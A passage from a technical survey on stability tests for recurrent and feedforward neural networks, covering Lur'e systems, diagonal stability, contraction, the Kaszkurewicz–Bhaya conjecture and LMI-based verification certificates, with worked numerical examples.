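| Circle LMI | g < 4/3 | a < 2 |
| Popov LMI | g < 2 | every a |
| Forti and Tesi | g < 2 | every a |
| Stable for every linear activation | g < 2 | every a |

Zhang and colleagues divide the whole literature in a similar way. Norm-based tests use only the absolute values of the weights and have no adjustable parameters, whereas diagonal stability tests distinguish excitation from inhibition and include the free matrix Λ. They add that norm-based tests are simpler to check and that researchers began using LMIs for these networks in 2002.

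### Which conditions are necessary

Diagonal stability is sufficient, but for general W nobody has proved a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. If the activation slopes have no upper limit, one necessary condition is that no eigenvalue of W has a positive real part. If one did, giving every activation the slope h at the equilibrium would make the linearization −D + hW unstable for large h.

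This condition is not sufficient. The matrix

```
W  =    1    −3
        1    −2
```

has the eigenvalues −½ ± j(√3/2). Neuron 1 excites itself, and neuron 2 restrains it. But if neuron 2 is nearly saturated at the equilibrium and neuron 1 is steep, nothing restrains neuron 1 and the equilibrium is unstable.

When W is normal, the eigenvalue condition is also sufficient, according to Zhang and colleagues. The eigenvalues of ½(W + Wᵀ) are then the real parts of those of W, so taking Λ = I proves stability. By this theorem, the pair is absolutely stable for any slopes, but the ring is not absolutely stable, whatever its gain. The ring becomes absolutely stable if each neuron also inhibits itself with strength at least g/2. *New necessary and sufficient conditions for absolute stability of neural networks* (2007) uses a condition from Lie algebra theory to generalize the result for normal matrices.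 It also constructs sets of suitable weight matrices, which can include non-normal ones.

The uniqueness of the equilibrium is easier to characterize than its stability. Zhang and colleagues credit Forti, Manetti and Marini with showing that, for bounded, strictly increasing activations, the equilibrium is unique in every case exactly when −W is a *P₀ matrix*, meaning that none of its principal minors is negative. (A principal minor is the determinant left after deleting some rows and the columns with the same numbers.) Equivalently, K − W is invertible for every positive diagonal K. If two equilibria existed, with ψᵢ = sᵢzᵢ for some slopes sᵢ > 0, the equation Dz = Wψ would give (K − W)ψ = 0 with kᵢ = dᵢ/sᵢ, which is impossible if K − W is invertible.

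For symmetric W, −W is P₀ exactly when W is negative semidefinite, so uniqueness implies stability. This implication can fail when W is asymmetric. For the ring, the principal minors of −W are 0, 0 and g³, so the equilibrium is always unique, yet the network can oscillate. For networks whose activations are zero below a threshold and linear above it, the corresponding condition is that all principal minors of I − W are positive. *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks* notes that an earlier work had claimed this without a proper proof.

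### The Kaszkurewicz–Bhaya conjecture

In a 1995 comment on the symmetric theorem, E. Kaszkurewicz and A. Bhaya claimed that their own sufficient condition already included the theorem's "if" half. Liang and Wu (1998), in *A comment on comments on 'necessary and sufficient condition for absolute stability'*, pointed out that this claim was incorrect under the conditions Kaszkurewicz and Bhaya had stated. It is plausible at first sight because every symmetric negative semidefinite W satisfies diagonal semistability with Λ = I. Liang and Wu also showed that a conjecture in the 1995 comment would include the "if" half.

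The conjecture, in the wording of Liang and Wang (2000), in *A proof of kaszkurewicz and bhaya's conjecture on absolute stability*, is that a network is absolutely stable if and only if all eigenvalues of

(W − D₁)D₂

have negative real parts for every choice of positive diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂. This matrix describes a linear network whose activations have the slopes D₂ and whose decay rates are D₁D₂. The conjecture therefore means that a network is absolutely stable if it is stable for every set of linear activations and decay rates. It is Aizerman's idea again, with many nonlinearities and no upper limit on the sector.

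Kaszkurewicz and Bhaya proved that the condition is necessary, and Liang and Wang proved that it is also sufficient for two neurons. For smooth activations, the two-neuron result also follows from the two-dimensional Markus–Yamabe conjecture, which is true. The linearization of the network at any state x is −D + Wφ′(x). This equals (W − D₁)D₂ with D₂ = φ′(x) and D₁ = Dφ′(x)⁻¹, so the condition makes every linearization stable. The Markus–Yamabe conjecture is false in three dimensions, but its polynomial counterexample is not a network of this type. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues reported that it was still unknown whether the condition is sufficient for more than two neurons.

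In *Necessary and sufficient condition for absolute exponential stability*, Liang and Yamaguchi (1997) showed that when all connections between different neurons are excitatory, a network with weight matrix W is absolutely stable, with exponential convergence, if and only if −W is an *M-matrix*, meaning that it has no positive entries off the diagonal and no eigenvalue with a negative real part. For example, suppose two neurons excite each other with weights 2 and 0.4 and inhibit themselves with weight −1. The eigenvalues of −W are 1 ± √0.8, both positive, so the network settles however steep the activations are. If the product of the two excitatory weights exceeded 1, one eigenvalue of W would be positive and steep activations would destabilize the network. Exponential convergence matters in an optimization circuit because it lets a designer estimate when the answer will be accurate enough.

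For weights of both signs, the most general sufficient condition that Zhang and colleagues knew of is *additive diagonal stability*, which Liang and Wang (2001), in *An additive diagonal-stability condition for absolute exponential stability*, used to prove exponential convergence. It requires that for every positive diagonal D₁ there be a positive diagonal D₂ for which

D₂(W − D₁) + (W − D₁)ᵀD₂ is negative definite.

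With D₁ = DG⁻¹ and D₂ = Λ, this is Forti and Tesi's condition for finite slopes, imposed for every set of slope limits and decay rates. It is weaker than diagonal semistability because Λ may vary with the slope limits and decay rates. Suppose that neuron 2 drives neuron 1 with weight 4 and there are no other connections. This network is stable for any activations, but ΛW + WᵀΛ has zeros on its diagonal and 4λ₁ off it, so no Λ makes it negative semidefinite. However, for given entries δ₁ and δ₂ of D₁, any Λ with λ₂ > 4λ₁/(δ₁δ₂) satisfies the additive condition. As the slope limits grow, δ₁ and δ₂ shrink and λ₂ has to grow relative to λ₁, so no single Λ works for all slope limits.

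The additive condition covers every diagonally semistable −W. It also covers *H-matrices* with no positive diagonal entries, whose self-inhibition outweighs the other connections whatever their signs. Hu and Wang (2003), in *Absolute exponential stability of a class of continuous-time recurrent neural networks*, extended the result to all nondecreasing, locally Lipschitz activations. Liang and Wang proved that the condition is also necessary for two neurons. For three or more, additive diagonal stability is known to be sufficient, and the Kaszkurewicz–Bhaya condition is known to be necessary.

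### Contraction, a stronger property

The theorems of the 1990s concern convergence to an equilibrium under a constant input. Contraction is a stronger property. Any two trajectories of a *contracting* network under the same input approach each other exponentially in a fixed norm, even if the input varies over time. If the input is constant, this implies that the network has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory.

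Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, give conditions under which a network contracts for every activation with slopes in [0, 1]. For the Hopfield network ẋ = −x + Wφ(x) + u, the condition is that some positive definite P and some positive diagonal Q make the matrix

```
−2(1 − c)P     PW + Q
WᵀP + Q        −2Q
```

negative semidefinite. The distance between two trajectories, measured as √(zᵀPz), then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). For c = 0, this is the matrix of the circle LMI with D = I. A network that passes the circle test therefore does more than settle. The slope restriction gives a sector inequality for the difference between any two trajectories, so the old proof applies to every pair of them, and not only to a trajectory and an equilibrium.

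They also treat the *firing-rate network* ẋ = −x + φ(Wx + u), in which the activation acts on the weighted sum. W satisfies the condition for one type of network exactly when Wᵀ satisfies the condition for the other. The firing-rate condition has P + QW in place of WᵀP + Q in the lower left corner, and applying it to vectors whose two halves are equal leaves

QW + WᵀQ ⪯ 2Q − 2cP,

where ⪯ means that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is positive semidefinite. So I − W is diagonally stable with Λ = Q, and every network that meets the 2026 conditions also meets Forti and Tesi's.

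The converse holds for symmetric W. Gokhale and colleagues obtain contraction at the rate 1 − α if the largest eigenvalue α of W lies between 0 and 1, and at the rate 1 if no eigenvalue is positive. Neither rate can be improved, because the network converges at the rate 1 − α when φ(x) = x and at the rate 1 when φ = 0.

For asymmetric W the converse fails, and their counterexample is the pair with a = 4. A quadratic norm would have to shrink both when the slopes of the two activations are 1 and 0 and when they are 0 and 1. If pᵢⱼ are the entries of P, these conditions require p₂₂ > 4p₁₁ and p₁₁ > 4p₂₂, which contradict each other. For general a, the factor 4 becomes a²/4, so the contradiction first appears at a = 2, the limit of the circle LMI.

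*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), the longer version of the work, calls its conditions "sharp" in the limited sense that the S-procedure, applied to the same slope inequalities, yields no tighter condition. As with the circle criterion, an exact test for a given quadratic norm would have to check all 2ⁿ combinations of extreme slopes, while the LMI can be solved in polynomial time.

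The conditions also lead to an explicit formula for the weights they allow. For the firing-rate network these are exactly the matrices

W = 2√(1 − c)·Q^(−½)SP^½ − Q⁻¹P,

where S is any matrix that does not lengthen any vector. A designer can choose P, Q and S freely and obtain a contracting network every time, without solving an LMI.

Contraction matters when the input changes with time. The pair with a = 4 and φ = tanh converges to a single equilibrium for every constant input, but a changing input can make small deviations from its trajectory grow. The slopes of φ are close to 1 and 0 at the state (0, 5), and close to 0 and 1 at (5, 0). If the input u(t) holds the state near each of these points in turn for 1.2 time units and moves it quickly between them, a small deviation can grow by a factor of about 1.9 in each cycle, so the network is not contracting in any fixed norm.

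## Trained recurrent and multilayer networks as Lur'e systems

The designer of an optimization circuit can choose weights that satisfy a stability condition. In the 1990s engineers also trained recurrent networks on data, often to model or control a machine whose equations they did not know. A learning algorithm usually sets the weights to fit the data without regard to stability, so someone has to check afterward whether the network settles. The conservatism of a sufficient stability test matters more for these networks, because one that fails the test has no guarantee even if it is stable, whereas a circuit designer can try other weights.

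### What training changed

Most trained networks run in discrete time because measurements come as samples. The simplest is x⁺ = Wφ(x) + b, where x⁺ is the next state and the constant vector b holds the *biases*, which the learning algorithm adjusts along with the weights. Many trained networks also pass signals through several layers of neurons within one time step.

Stability is harder to achieve in discrete time. When φ has slopes in [0, 1], the continuous-time neuron ẋ = −x + wφ(x) settles for every w < 1, however strong the inhibition. The discrete-time neuron x⁺ = wφ(x) settles for every such φ only if −1 < w < 1, because strong inhibition makes it overshoot. With w = −1.5 and φ = tanh, it keeps alternating between 1.288 and −1.288.

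### Stacking the layers

Nikolakopoulou, Hong and Braatz (2022), in *Dynamic state feedback controller and observer design*, show how to write a recurrent network with any number of layers as a Lur'e system. Take two layers, whose outputs are p₁ and p₂:

p₁ = φ(W₀x + b₀), p₂ = φ(W₁p₁ + b₁), x⁺ = Ax + W₂p₂ + b₂.

Now collect the inputs of all the neurons in one long vector y and their outputs in another, p. The network becomes

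x⁺ = Ax + Bp + b₂, y = Cx + Fp + c, p = φ(y),

with c = (b₀, b₁) and the matrices

```
B = [ 0   W₂ ]      C = [ W₀ ]      F = [ 0    0 ]
                        [ 0  ]          [ W₁   0 ]
```

The function φ again acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron has its own sector inequality. The new element is the direct feedthrough F, through which one layer drives the next within the same time step. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues point out that much of the Lur'e literature sets F to zero to simplify the proofs, which limits those results to networks with a single hidden layer.

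Feedthrough can leave the equations without a unique solution. For example, if a neuron acts on itself within the same step according to y = x + 2max(0, y), the equation has no solution for x = 1 and two for x = −1. This cannot happen in a layered network, because the nonzero blocks of F all lie below its diagonal, so one can compute the layers in order.

The circle LMI carries over with two changes. In discrete time V = xᵀPx must fall from one step to the next, so V(x⁺) − V(x) replaces V̇, and the sector inequalities now contain F. With Γ the diagonal matrix of their weights and K that of the sector limits, the matrix that must be negative definite is

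```
AᵀPA − P        AᵀPB + CᵀΓ
BᵀPA + ΓC       BᵀPB + ΓF + FᵀΓ − 2ΓK⁻¹
```

An extra layer of 20 neurons adds only 20 unknowns, one weight per neuron, but it also adds 20 rows and columns to the matrix.

Two neurons in series are enough to see the stacking at work. Let p₁ = φ(x), p₂ = φ(4p₁) and x⁺ = 0.2p₂, with slopes in [0, 1]. Take V = x² and the weights 1 and 1/16. Then

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2p₁(x − p₁) + (1/8)p₂(4p₁ − p₂) = −(x − p₁)² − (p₁ − p₂/4)² − 0.0225p₂².

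The right-hand side is negative unless x and both outputs are zero, so the network is stable. No proof of this kind exists with equal weights of any size, because the connection of strength 4 inside the network outweighs the negative terms. For general strengths w₁ and w₂ in place of 4 and 0.2, the LMI has a solution whenever |w₁w₂| < 1. Making both activations linear shows that this limit is exact.

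### Biases and the shifted sector

With nonzero biases, the equilibrium is generally not at the origin. As with the Hopfield network, we can measure every signal from its equilibrium value, but in a layered network this includes the signals at every neuron as well as the state. The biases then cancel, and activations with slopes in [0, k] again give shifted functions in the sector [0, k] for any biases. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues use this fact because an engineer controlling a real plant usually does not know in advance which constant input will hold it at the desired state.

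A trained network has definite biases, however, and knowing them can make the sector smaller. Add a bias of 3.446 to the oscillating neuron, so that

x⁺ = −1.5tanh(x) + 3.446.

Its equilibrium is x̄ = 2, where tanh is nearly flat. With z = x − 2, the ratio of tanh(z + 2) − tanh(2) to z is never more than about 0.582. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most 1.5 × 0.582 ≈ 0.87, and the neuron settles from every starting point. A test that uses only the slope range [0, 1] cannot prove this, because the same proof would apply with zero bias, where the neuron oscillates. The sector [0, 0.582] is valid only for this bias, so a constant external input, which acts like a change of bias, would require a new calculation.

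### Bounds on the size of the weights

In 1994 Liang Jin, Peter Nikiforuk and Madan Gupta derived conditions on the weight matrix under which a discrete-time recurrent network is absolutely stable. They used a theorem of Ostrowski on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Let Rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i and Cᵢ the sum in column i. By Ostrowski's theorem, no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the largest of the numbers

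Rᵢ^γ · Cᵢ^(1−γ),

where one may choose any γ between 0 and 1.

Let |W| be the matrix of absolute values of the weights, z the deviation from equilibrium, and z⁺ the deviation one step later. For slopes in [0, 1], each entry of |z⁺| is at most the corresponding entry of |W||z|. The network therefore settles to equilibrium if all eigenvalues of |W| are smaller than 1 in absolute value, which can be checked with Ostrowski's bound on the eigenvalues in terms of row and column sums.

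Anyone can do this calculation by hand, but it ignores the signs of the weights. Consider

```
W  =   0.6    0.6
      −0.6    0.6
```

All row and column sums are 1.2, so the bound fails for every γ. The network still settles, because W only rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.85, and the activations cannot lengthen a deviation. We can prove this by measuring the length of the whole vector instead of adding up its entries.

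### NLq systems and training under a constraint

Johan Suykens, Joos Vandewalle and Bart De Moor in Leuven extended this idea to several layers. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, define an *NLq system* as an alternating sequence of linear maps and static sector-bounded nonlinearities, with q layers. For q = 2 and no external input it has the form

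x⁺ = φ(V₁φ(V₂x)).

They list multilayer Hopfield networks, digital filters that overflow, and the Lur'e problem as special cases. They also treat networks that receive any input signal of finite energy, whereas earlier training procedures dealt with specific reference signals.

Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, name three types of stability criteria. The simplest is *diagonal scaling*. If |φ(y)| ≤ |y| for each neuron, φ cannot lengthen a vector, even if one first multiplies each of its entries by a positive number of its own. It is therefore enough to find positive diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ for which

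‖D₁V₁D₂⁻¹‖ · ‖D₂V₂D₁⁻¹‖ < 1,

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which a matrix lengthens a vector. For one layer the condition is ‖DVD⁻¹‖ < 1. Suppose that x₁⁺ = φ(0.5x₁ + 4x₂) and x₂⁺ = φ(0.5x₂). The weight matrix has a norm of about 4.1, but multiplying x₂ by 16 reduces the connection of strength 4 to 0.25 and the norm to 0.64, which proves stability.

The other two types allow scaling matrices that are not diagonal. This gives more freedom, but with a general matrix P, an activation can increase a vector's length |Px|, by at most a factor of the *condition number* ‖P‖·‖P⁻¹‖. A criterion can either multiply the norms by this factor or require PᵀP to be *diagonally dominant*, with each diagonal entry so much larger than the rest of its row that little lengthening is possible.

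The Leuven group used the criteria during training as well as afterward. Narendra's *dynamic backpropagation* adjusts the weights of a recurrent model by computing how its error over time depends on each weight. Suykens and colleagues added an NLq condition as a constraint, so that the procedure can only return stable models. In their example, the data came from a stable system disturbed by noise, and ordinary training could produce a model that oscillates forever. With the constraint, this did not happen. The group's control work in *NLq Theory* (1996) applies the same approach to a trained model connected to a trained controller, and engineers in Leuven tried it on a real ball rolling along a tilting beam. The constraint also excludes every stable model that fails the test, including some that may fit the data better.

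Nguyen's (2012) thesis, *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Dissipativity*, replaced the constraint with a penalty. Its training algorithm adds stability criteria to the usual mean squared error and computes how the largest eigenvalue of the test matrix changes with each weight. Nguyen tried it on two neural control systems, one for magnetic levitation.

Suykens and colleagues (1999), in *Lur'e systems with multilayer perceptron and recurrent neural networks*, gave matrix inequalities for the absolute stability of continuous-time networks with two hidden layers and proposed using them as another training constraint. Two years later, in a comment in the same journal, Jan Bendtsen and Klaus Trangbaek of Aalborg University showed that some of the paper's claims and expressions were incorrect. Networks with feedthrough need careful treatment in continuous time because a sector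 condition alone does not bound the derivative of an integral term in the Lyapunov function V.

### Weights that keep changing

Some networks go on learning while they control a machine. Even if every weight matrix along the way gives a stable network, the changing network may be unstable. Take the pair

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − a(t)φ(x₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + 25φ(x₁),

which is stable for every constant a > 0 and all slopes in [0, 1]. Let φ = tanh, and switch a between 1 and 4 as the state circles the origin, with a = 1 while x₁ is returning to zero and a = 4 while x₂ is. Near the origin, switching doubles x₁ in each half-turn. The half-turn lasts about 0.47 time units, during which the decay terms reduce the state by a factor of only 0.62, so the oscillation grows by about 25%.

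In *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation* (1999), Steil and Ritter asked how far the weights can change, at any speed, before stability can fail. Their network is ẋ = −Dx + (W + ΔW(t))φ(x), where each changing weight stays within its own interval. It has no biases, so the origin remains an equilibrium as the weights change.

Earlier methods treated both the gains φ(xᵢ)/xᵢ and the changing weights as arbitrary functions of time. They then had to check every combination of extreme values, 2ᴺ combinations for N changing weights alone. Steil and Ritter instead gave each changing weight its own feedback element:

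1. Leave the lower end of the weight's interval in the matrix W.
2. Represent the rest of wᵢⱼφ(xⱼ) as kᵢⱼ(t)xⱼ, where kᵢⱼ(t) lies between zero and the width of the interval.
3. Apply Popov's criterion for several nonlinearities, with an integral term for each activation and none for the elements that vary with time.

The third step keeps the advantage of Popov's criterion for the activations, which are static, but does not apply it to the changing weights, for which it would be invalid. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the resulting condition into an LMI. With 20 neurons and all 400 weights changing within given intervals, the LMI has 650 unknowns, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of interval endpoints.

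Finding the widest intervals requires treating the widths k̄ᵢⱼ as unknowns too. They appear in the LMI only in the products pᵢⱼ/k̄ᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the weight of a sector inequality, so Steil and Ritter made rᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ/k̄ᵢⱼ a new unknown and maximized the sum of pᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ. This makes the widths large but does not maximize any particular one. As they wrote it, the problem has no maximum if the objective can be positive, because multiplying every unknown by 10 multiplies the objective by 10 and still satisfies all the constraints. Fixing the sum of the rᵢⱼ prevents this.

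They illustrated the construction with two neurons but reported no numerical test. For the pair with the weight 25, if a(t) is at least 1, their test cannot certify an upper limit above about 1.98, because the class includes linear activations, for which the test implies the circle criterion. Switching between the two extremes at the moments described above destabilizes the pair only when the upper limit exceeds about 2.7.

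For constant weights, Steil and Ritter noted that Forti and Tesi's diagonal stability condition is a special case of theirs, obtained by choosing the Popov terms so that the frequency drops out. The converse also holds, because at ω = 0 the integral terms vanish and Popov's condition reduces to Forti and Tesi's. The Popov LMI and the much smaller diagonal stability test therefore certify the same fixed-weight Hopfield networks.

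### Fixed weights, and an alternative to sector tests

Nikita Barabanov, who had built counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture, studied trained networks with Danil Prokhorov. In *Stability analysis of discrete-time recurrent neural networks* (2002), they fix the weights at their trained values and ask whether the network converges exponentially from every state when it has no external input. They change the state variables to put the equations in a form that absolute stability theory can handle, and then solve LMIs. The activations must be monotone and sector-bounded. They stress that their approach, unlike previous treatments, readily allows for nonzero biases, and they recover several then-recent stability results as special cases. Their examples are recurrent multilayer perceptrons, which are networks with several layers and feedback from earlier time steps.

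These tests still proved too weak for many networks. *Stability of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks and Nonlinear optimization problems* (2015) explains that a network meets the frequency criterion exactly when a quadratic Lyapunov function exists for the whole class of nonlinearities, so a stable network can still fail it. A related thesis, *Optimization Problems Arising in Stability Analysis of Discrete Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the results of both standard and advanced absolute stability criteria as "rather weak".

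Barabanov and Prokhorov (2003), in *A new method for stability analysis of nonlinear discrete-time systems*, therefore used a different method, which they called *reduction of dissipativity domain*. It starts from a region that every trajectory must enter. Such a region exists because the activations are bounded. The method then computes a smaller region that contains every state the network can reach from the first region, and repeats the step. If the regions shrink to the equilibrium, the network is globally stable.

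In the earlier example of the neuron x⁺ = −1.5tanh(x) + 3.446, every state is between 1.946 and 4.946 after one step, because tanh lies between −1 and 1. A second step narrows this range to between 1.946 and 2.006, and further steps shrink it toward the equilibrium at 2. This calculation uses the actual values of tanh, whereas an absolute stability test would use only bounds that many other functions also satisfy.

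With several neurons, intervals are not enough. For the rotating matrix with entries ±0.6 and φ = tanh, a small square around the origin does not map into itself, because the rotation carries its corners past its sides. A regular octagon centered on the origin does map into itself, because the activations move each point toward the axes, which keeps it inside, and W then rotates the octagon by 45 degrees onto its own shape and shrinks it. In general the regions are *polytopes*, which are bounded by flat faces, and the method in effect tests whether the network has a convex Lyapunov function. This function need not be quadratic, since its level sets can also have flat faces.

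Computing the next region is the difficult step. Placing a new face requires finding how far the network can carry any point of the current polytope in a given direction, which means maximizing a nonconvex function. An ordinary search may stop at a local maximum below the global one. The new region would then leave out states that the network can reach, making the proof invalid. The thesis on these optimization problems gives conditions under which such a function has at most one local maximum on any hyperplane, for a wide range of activations. It also proves that the method is more powerful than the absolute stability criteria. Unlike an LMI, the method requires a sequence of nonconvex searches, and the answer holds only for one set of weights, biases and activations.

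### A standard form

By the 2000s there were stability conditions for many kinds of recurrent network, each with its own equations. Several groups looked for one form that would cover them all, as NLq systems had done for layered networks in discrete time. *Stability analysis of discrete time recurrent neural networks* calls its version the "standard neural network model", a linear dynamic system connected to a bounded static nonlinearity, and also uses it for networks with delays. Kim, Patrón and Braatz (2011), in *Standard representation and stability analysis of dynamic artificial neural networks*, brought three classes into a *standard nonlinear operator form*:

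- *Neural state space models*, which compute the next state from the present state and input.
- *Global input–output models*, which predict the next output from past inputs and outputs. Collecting these past values in one vector gives the model a state.
- *Dynamic recurrent networks*, such as Hopfield's.

Kwang-Ki Kim, Ernesto Ríos-Patrón and Richard Braatz published the full treatment in 2018. They use the stacked system with the matrices A, B, C and F, which covers networks with any number of layers. To test a network, one finds these matrices, lists the sector and slope bounds of its activations, and applies the same LMIs as for any other network. Any improved LMI for Lur'e systems with feedthrough therefore applies to every network in this form, although the form itself makes no test less conservative. Researchers are still working on such improvements. *An Incremental Input-to-State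 Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2024) gives a condition less conservative than the others it considers. The condition guarantees that the effect of the starting point fades and that similar inputs lead to similar trajectories. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (2026) uses the stacked form to build networks that satisfy an energy inequality by construction.

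Nikolakopoulou and colleagues used the Lur'e form to design controllers. When both P and the feedback matrix K̄ are unknown, the condition contains their product and is no longer an LMI. Replacing them with the unknowns Q = P⁻¹ and Y = K̄Q makes the condition an LMI again, and solving it gives K̄ = YQ⁻¹. They also designed observers, which estimate states that no sensor measures. In their numerical example, a network with layers of three and two tanh neurons, the Lyapunov function of the estimation error falls by at least 74% at every step.

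Their main test was a simulated chemical process in which two tanks in series neutralize an acid of pH 3 with a base of pH 11. They trained a network with layers of four and two neurons on simulated data, designed the controller for this network, and then applied it to the original tank equations with a disturbed inflow and a noisy pH sensor. The controller quickly followed changes in the desired pH of the second tank. A conventional proportional–integral controller was slower far from pH 7 and let the pH vary widely near pH 7. For this process they solved only the non-strict LMI, which guarantees that small deviations stay small but not that they die out. This guarantee covers only the trained network, because the LMI does not include the tank equations.

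## What modern neural network verification took over

The stability tests for recurrent networks concern how a network behaves over time. In the late 2010s researchers also needed guarantees for feedforward networks, which turn an input into an output in a single pass. An image classifier, for example, can assign a different label to an image when its pixels are altered too slightly for a person to notice. Testing many altered images cannot rule out that another one will change the label. *Verification* means proving that the output stays in a safe set for every input in a given set.

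Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) solved this problem with the main steps of the circle criterion in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) analyzed feedforward networks that control a machine in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, which made the problem one of stability again.

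### A feedforward network in Lur'e form

Let v now be the vector of all the neurons' inputs and y the vector of their outputs. A network with two hidden layers is then

v = Cx + Fy + c, y = φ(v), f(x) = Hy + h,

with c = (b₀, b₁), h = b₂ and the matrices

```
C = [ W₀ ]      F = [ 0    0 ]      H = [ 0   W₂ ]
    [ 0  ]          [ W₁   0 ]
```

These are the stacked equations of a trained recurrent network without the equation for the next state, which leaves only the static nonlinearity with its feedthrough F. Additional layers put more weight matrices just below the diagonal of F and leave the other blocks at zero, so F is *strictly block lower triangular*.

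For a general F, the equation v = Cx + Fφ(v) + c may have no solution or several. Guiver and Logemann (2025) observe in *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough* that the literature rarely examines this question in detail. The equation has exactly one solution for every x and c if the function v − Fφ(v) is locally one-to-one and goes to infinity whenever v does. In a layered network, computing the layers in order gives a unique solution for any weights and activation functions.

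Richardson reaches the same conclusion through a matrix condition. For slopes in [0, 1], the solution is unique if

U(I − F) + (I − F)ᵀU is positive definite

for some positive diagonal U. This is Forti and Tesi's diagonal stability condition with F in place of the weight matrix W. The two conditions agree because v = Fφ(v) + Cx + c is also the equilibrium equation of the Hopfield network v̇ = −v + Fφ(v) + Cx + c, and their theorem guarantees exactly one equilibrium. In a layered network a suitable U always exists, since one can make its entries small enough from each layer to the next. For one connection of strength 4 from neuron 1 to neuron 2, any u₂ < u₁/4 works.

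This guarantee can fail if the network controls a plant with feedthrough. The last layer's output then reaches the first layer's input at the same instant, which adds a block in the upper right corner of F. Richardson excludes this case by assuming that the plant has no feedthrough.

### A certificate by hand

Consider a network with two hidden ReLU neurons,

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with |x| ≤ 1.

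This function equals |x|, so its largest value is 1. To prove f ≤ 1 in the classical way, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two neurons. ReLU lies in the sector [0, 1], which gives y₁(x − y₁) ≥ 0 and y₂(−x − y₂) ≥ 0. The input satisfies 1 − x² ≥ 0. The proof is the identity

1 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x²) + y₁(x − y₁) + y₂(−x − y₂) + ½(1 − y₁ − y₂)² + ½(x − y₁ + y₂)².

To check it, expand the right-hand side. The two squares add up to

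½ + ½x² + y₁² + y₂² − y₁ − y₂ − xy₁ + xy₂,

because the products y₁y₂ cancel. The first three terms add up to

½ − ½x² + xy₁ − y₁² − xy₂ − y₂².

The sum of the two lines is 1 − y₁ − y₂. When |x| ≤ 1, no term on the right-hand side of the identity is negative, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.

Every ingredient of the classical proof appears here. The terms y₁(x − y₁) and y₂(−x − y₂) are the sector bounds. Each neuron's inequality has its own weight, which happens to be 1 for both, and the input inequality has weight ½. The S-procedure subtracts these weighted inequalities from the claim, which leaves the two squares. Twice the remainder is a quadratic form in (x, y₁, y₂, 1) with the matrix

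```
 1   −1    1    0
−1    2    0   −1
 1    0    2   −1
 0   −1   −1    1
```

The matrix has eigenvalues 3, 3, 0 and 0, so it is positive semidefinite. It depends linearly on the three weights, so requiring it to be positive semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and a semidefinite programming (SDP) solver can find the weights.

A simpler method bounds each neuron's output separately by 1, which proves only that f ≤ 2. The certificate gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that the neurons receive x with opposite signs, so their outputs cannot both be large.

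As in an absolute stability proof, the result holds for every activation in the sector [0, 1]. The smallest value of f is 0, but these inequalities cannot prove any lower bound above −1, because the sector also contains min(0, v), for which f(x) = −|x|. Proving the correct lower bound requires another property of ReLU, such as y ≥ 0.

### The general certificate

Fazlyab and colleagues describe a box of inputs by one inequality per input, (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits, and give each inequality its own weight. They describe ellipsoids and polytopes in a similar way. The output property to be verified can be a linear bound, cᵀf(x) ≤ d. For a classifier with ten classes, nine such bounds together mean that the correct class scores at least as high as each of the others.

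The certificate is a matrix inequality with three parts,

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. Each part is the matrix of a quadratic form in the vector (x, y, 1). The form of M_in is the weighted sum of the input inequalities, that of M_mid is the weighted sum of the neuron inequalities, and that of M_out is 2(cᵀf(x) − d). For any x in the input set and the outputs y that the network produces from it, the first two forms are nonnegative. The third must therefore be at most zero, which is the claim. Since d appears linearly, a solver can also search for the smallest d that it can prove.

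The constant 1 in the vector departs from the usual form of quadratic constraints in control. A classical stability proof measures every signal from its equilibrium value, so no constants remain. Verification needs the constant because a bound such as |x| ≤ 1 has a fixed scale and the biases of a feedforward network do not cancel.

| Step | Circle criterion for a loop | Certificate for a feedforward network |
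|---|---|---|
| Claim | xᵀPx decreases along every trajectory | cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in the input set |
| Bounds on the activations | Sector or slope | Sector or slope |
| Weights | One per neuron | One per neuron, and optionally one per pair |
| Combination | S-procedure | S-procedure |
| Condition | LMI in P and the neuron weights | LMI in the input and neuron weights |
| Way of checking | Nyquist plot, later an SDP solver | SDP solver |

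The optional weights for pairs of neurons use the fact that all neurons have the same activation function. If its slopes lie in [0, 1], then so does the slope of the chord between the points (vᵢ, yᵢ) and (vⱼ, yⱼ) of two different neurons, which gives

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Suppose two neurons receive the same input x and the network's output is y₁ − y₂, which is always zero. The sector bounds allow y₁ = x and y₂ = 0, so for |x| ≤ 1 they cannot give an upper bound below 1 on the output. Because the inputs are equal, the chord inequality becomes −(y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0. Applying it with weight λ gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/(4λ), and increasing λ brings this bound arbitrarily close to zero.

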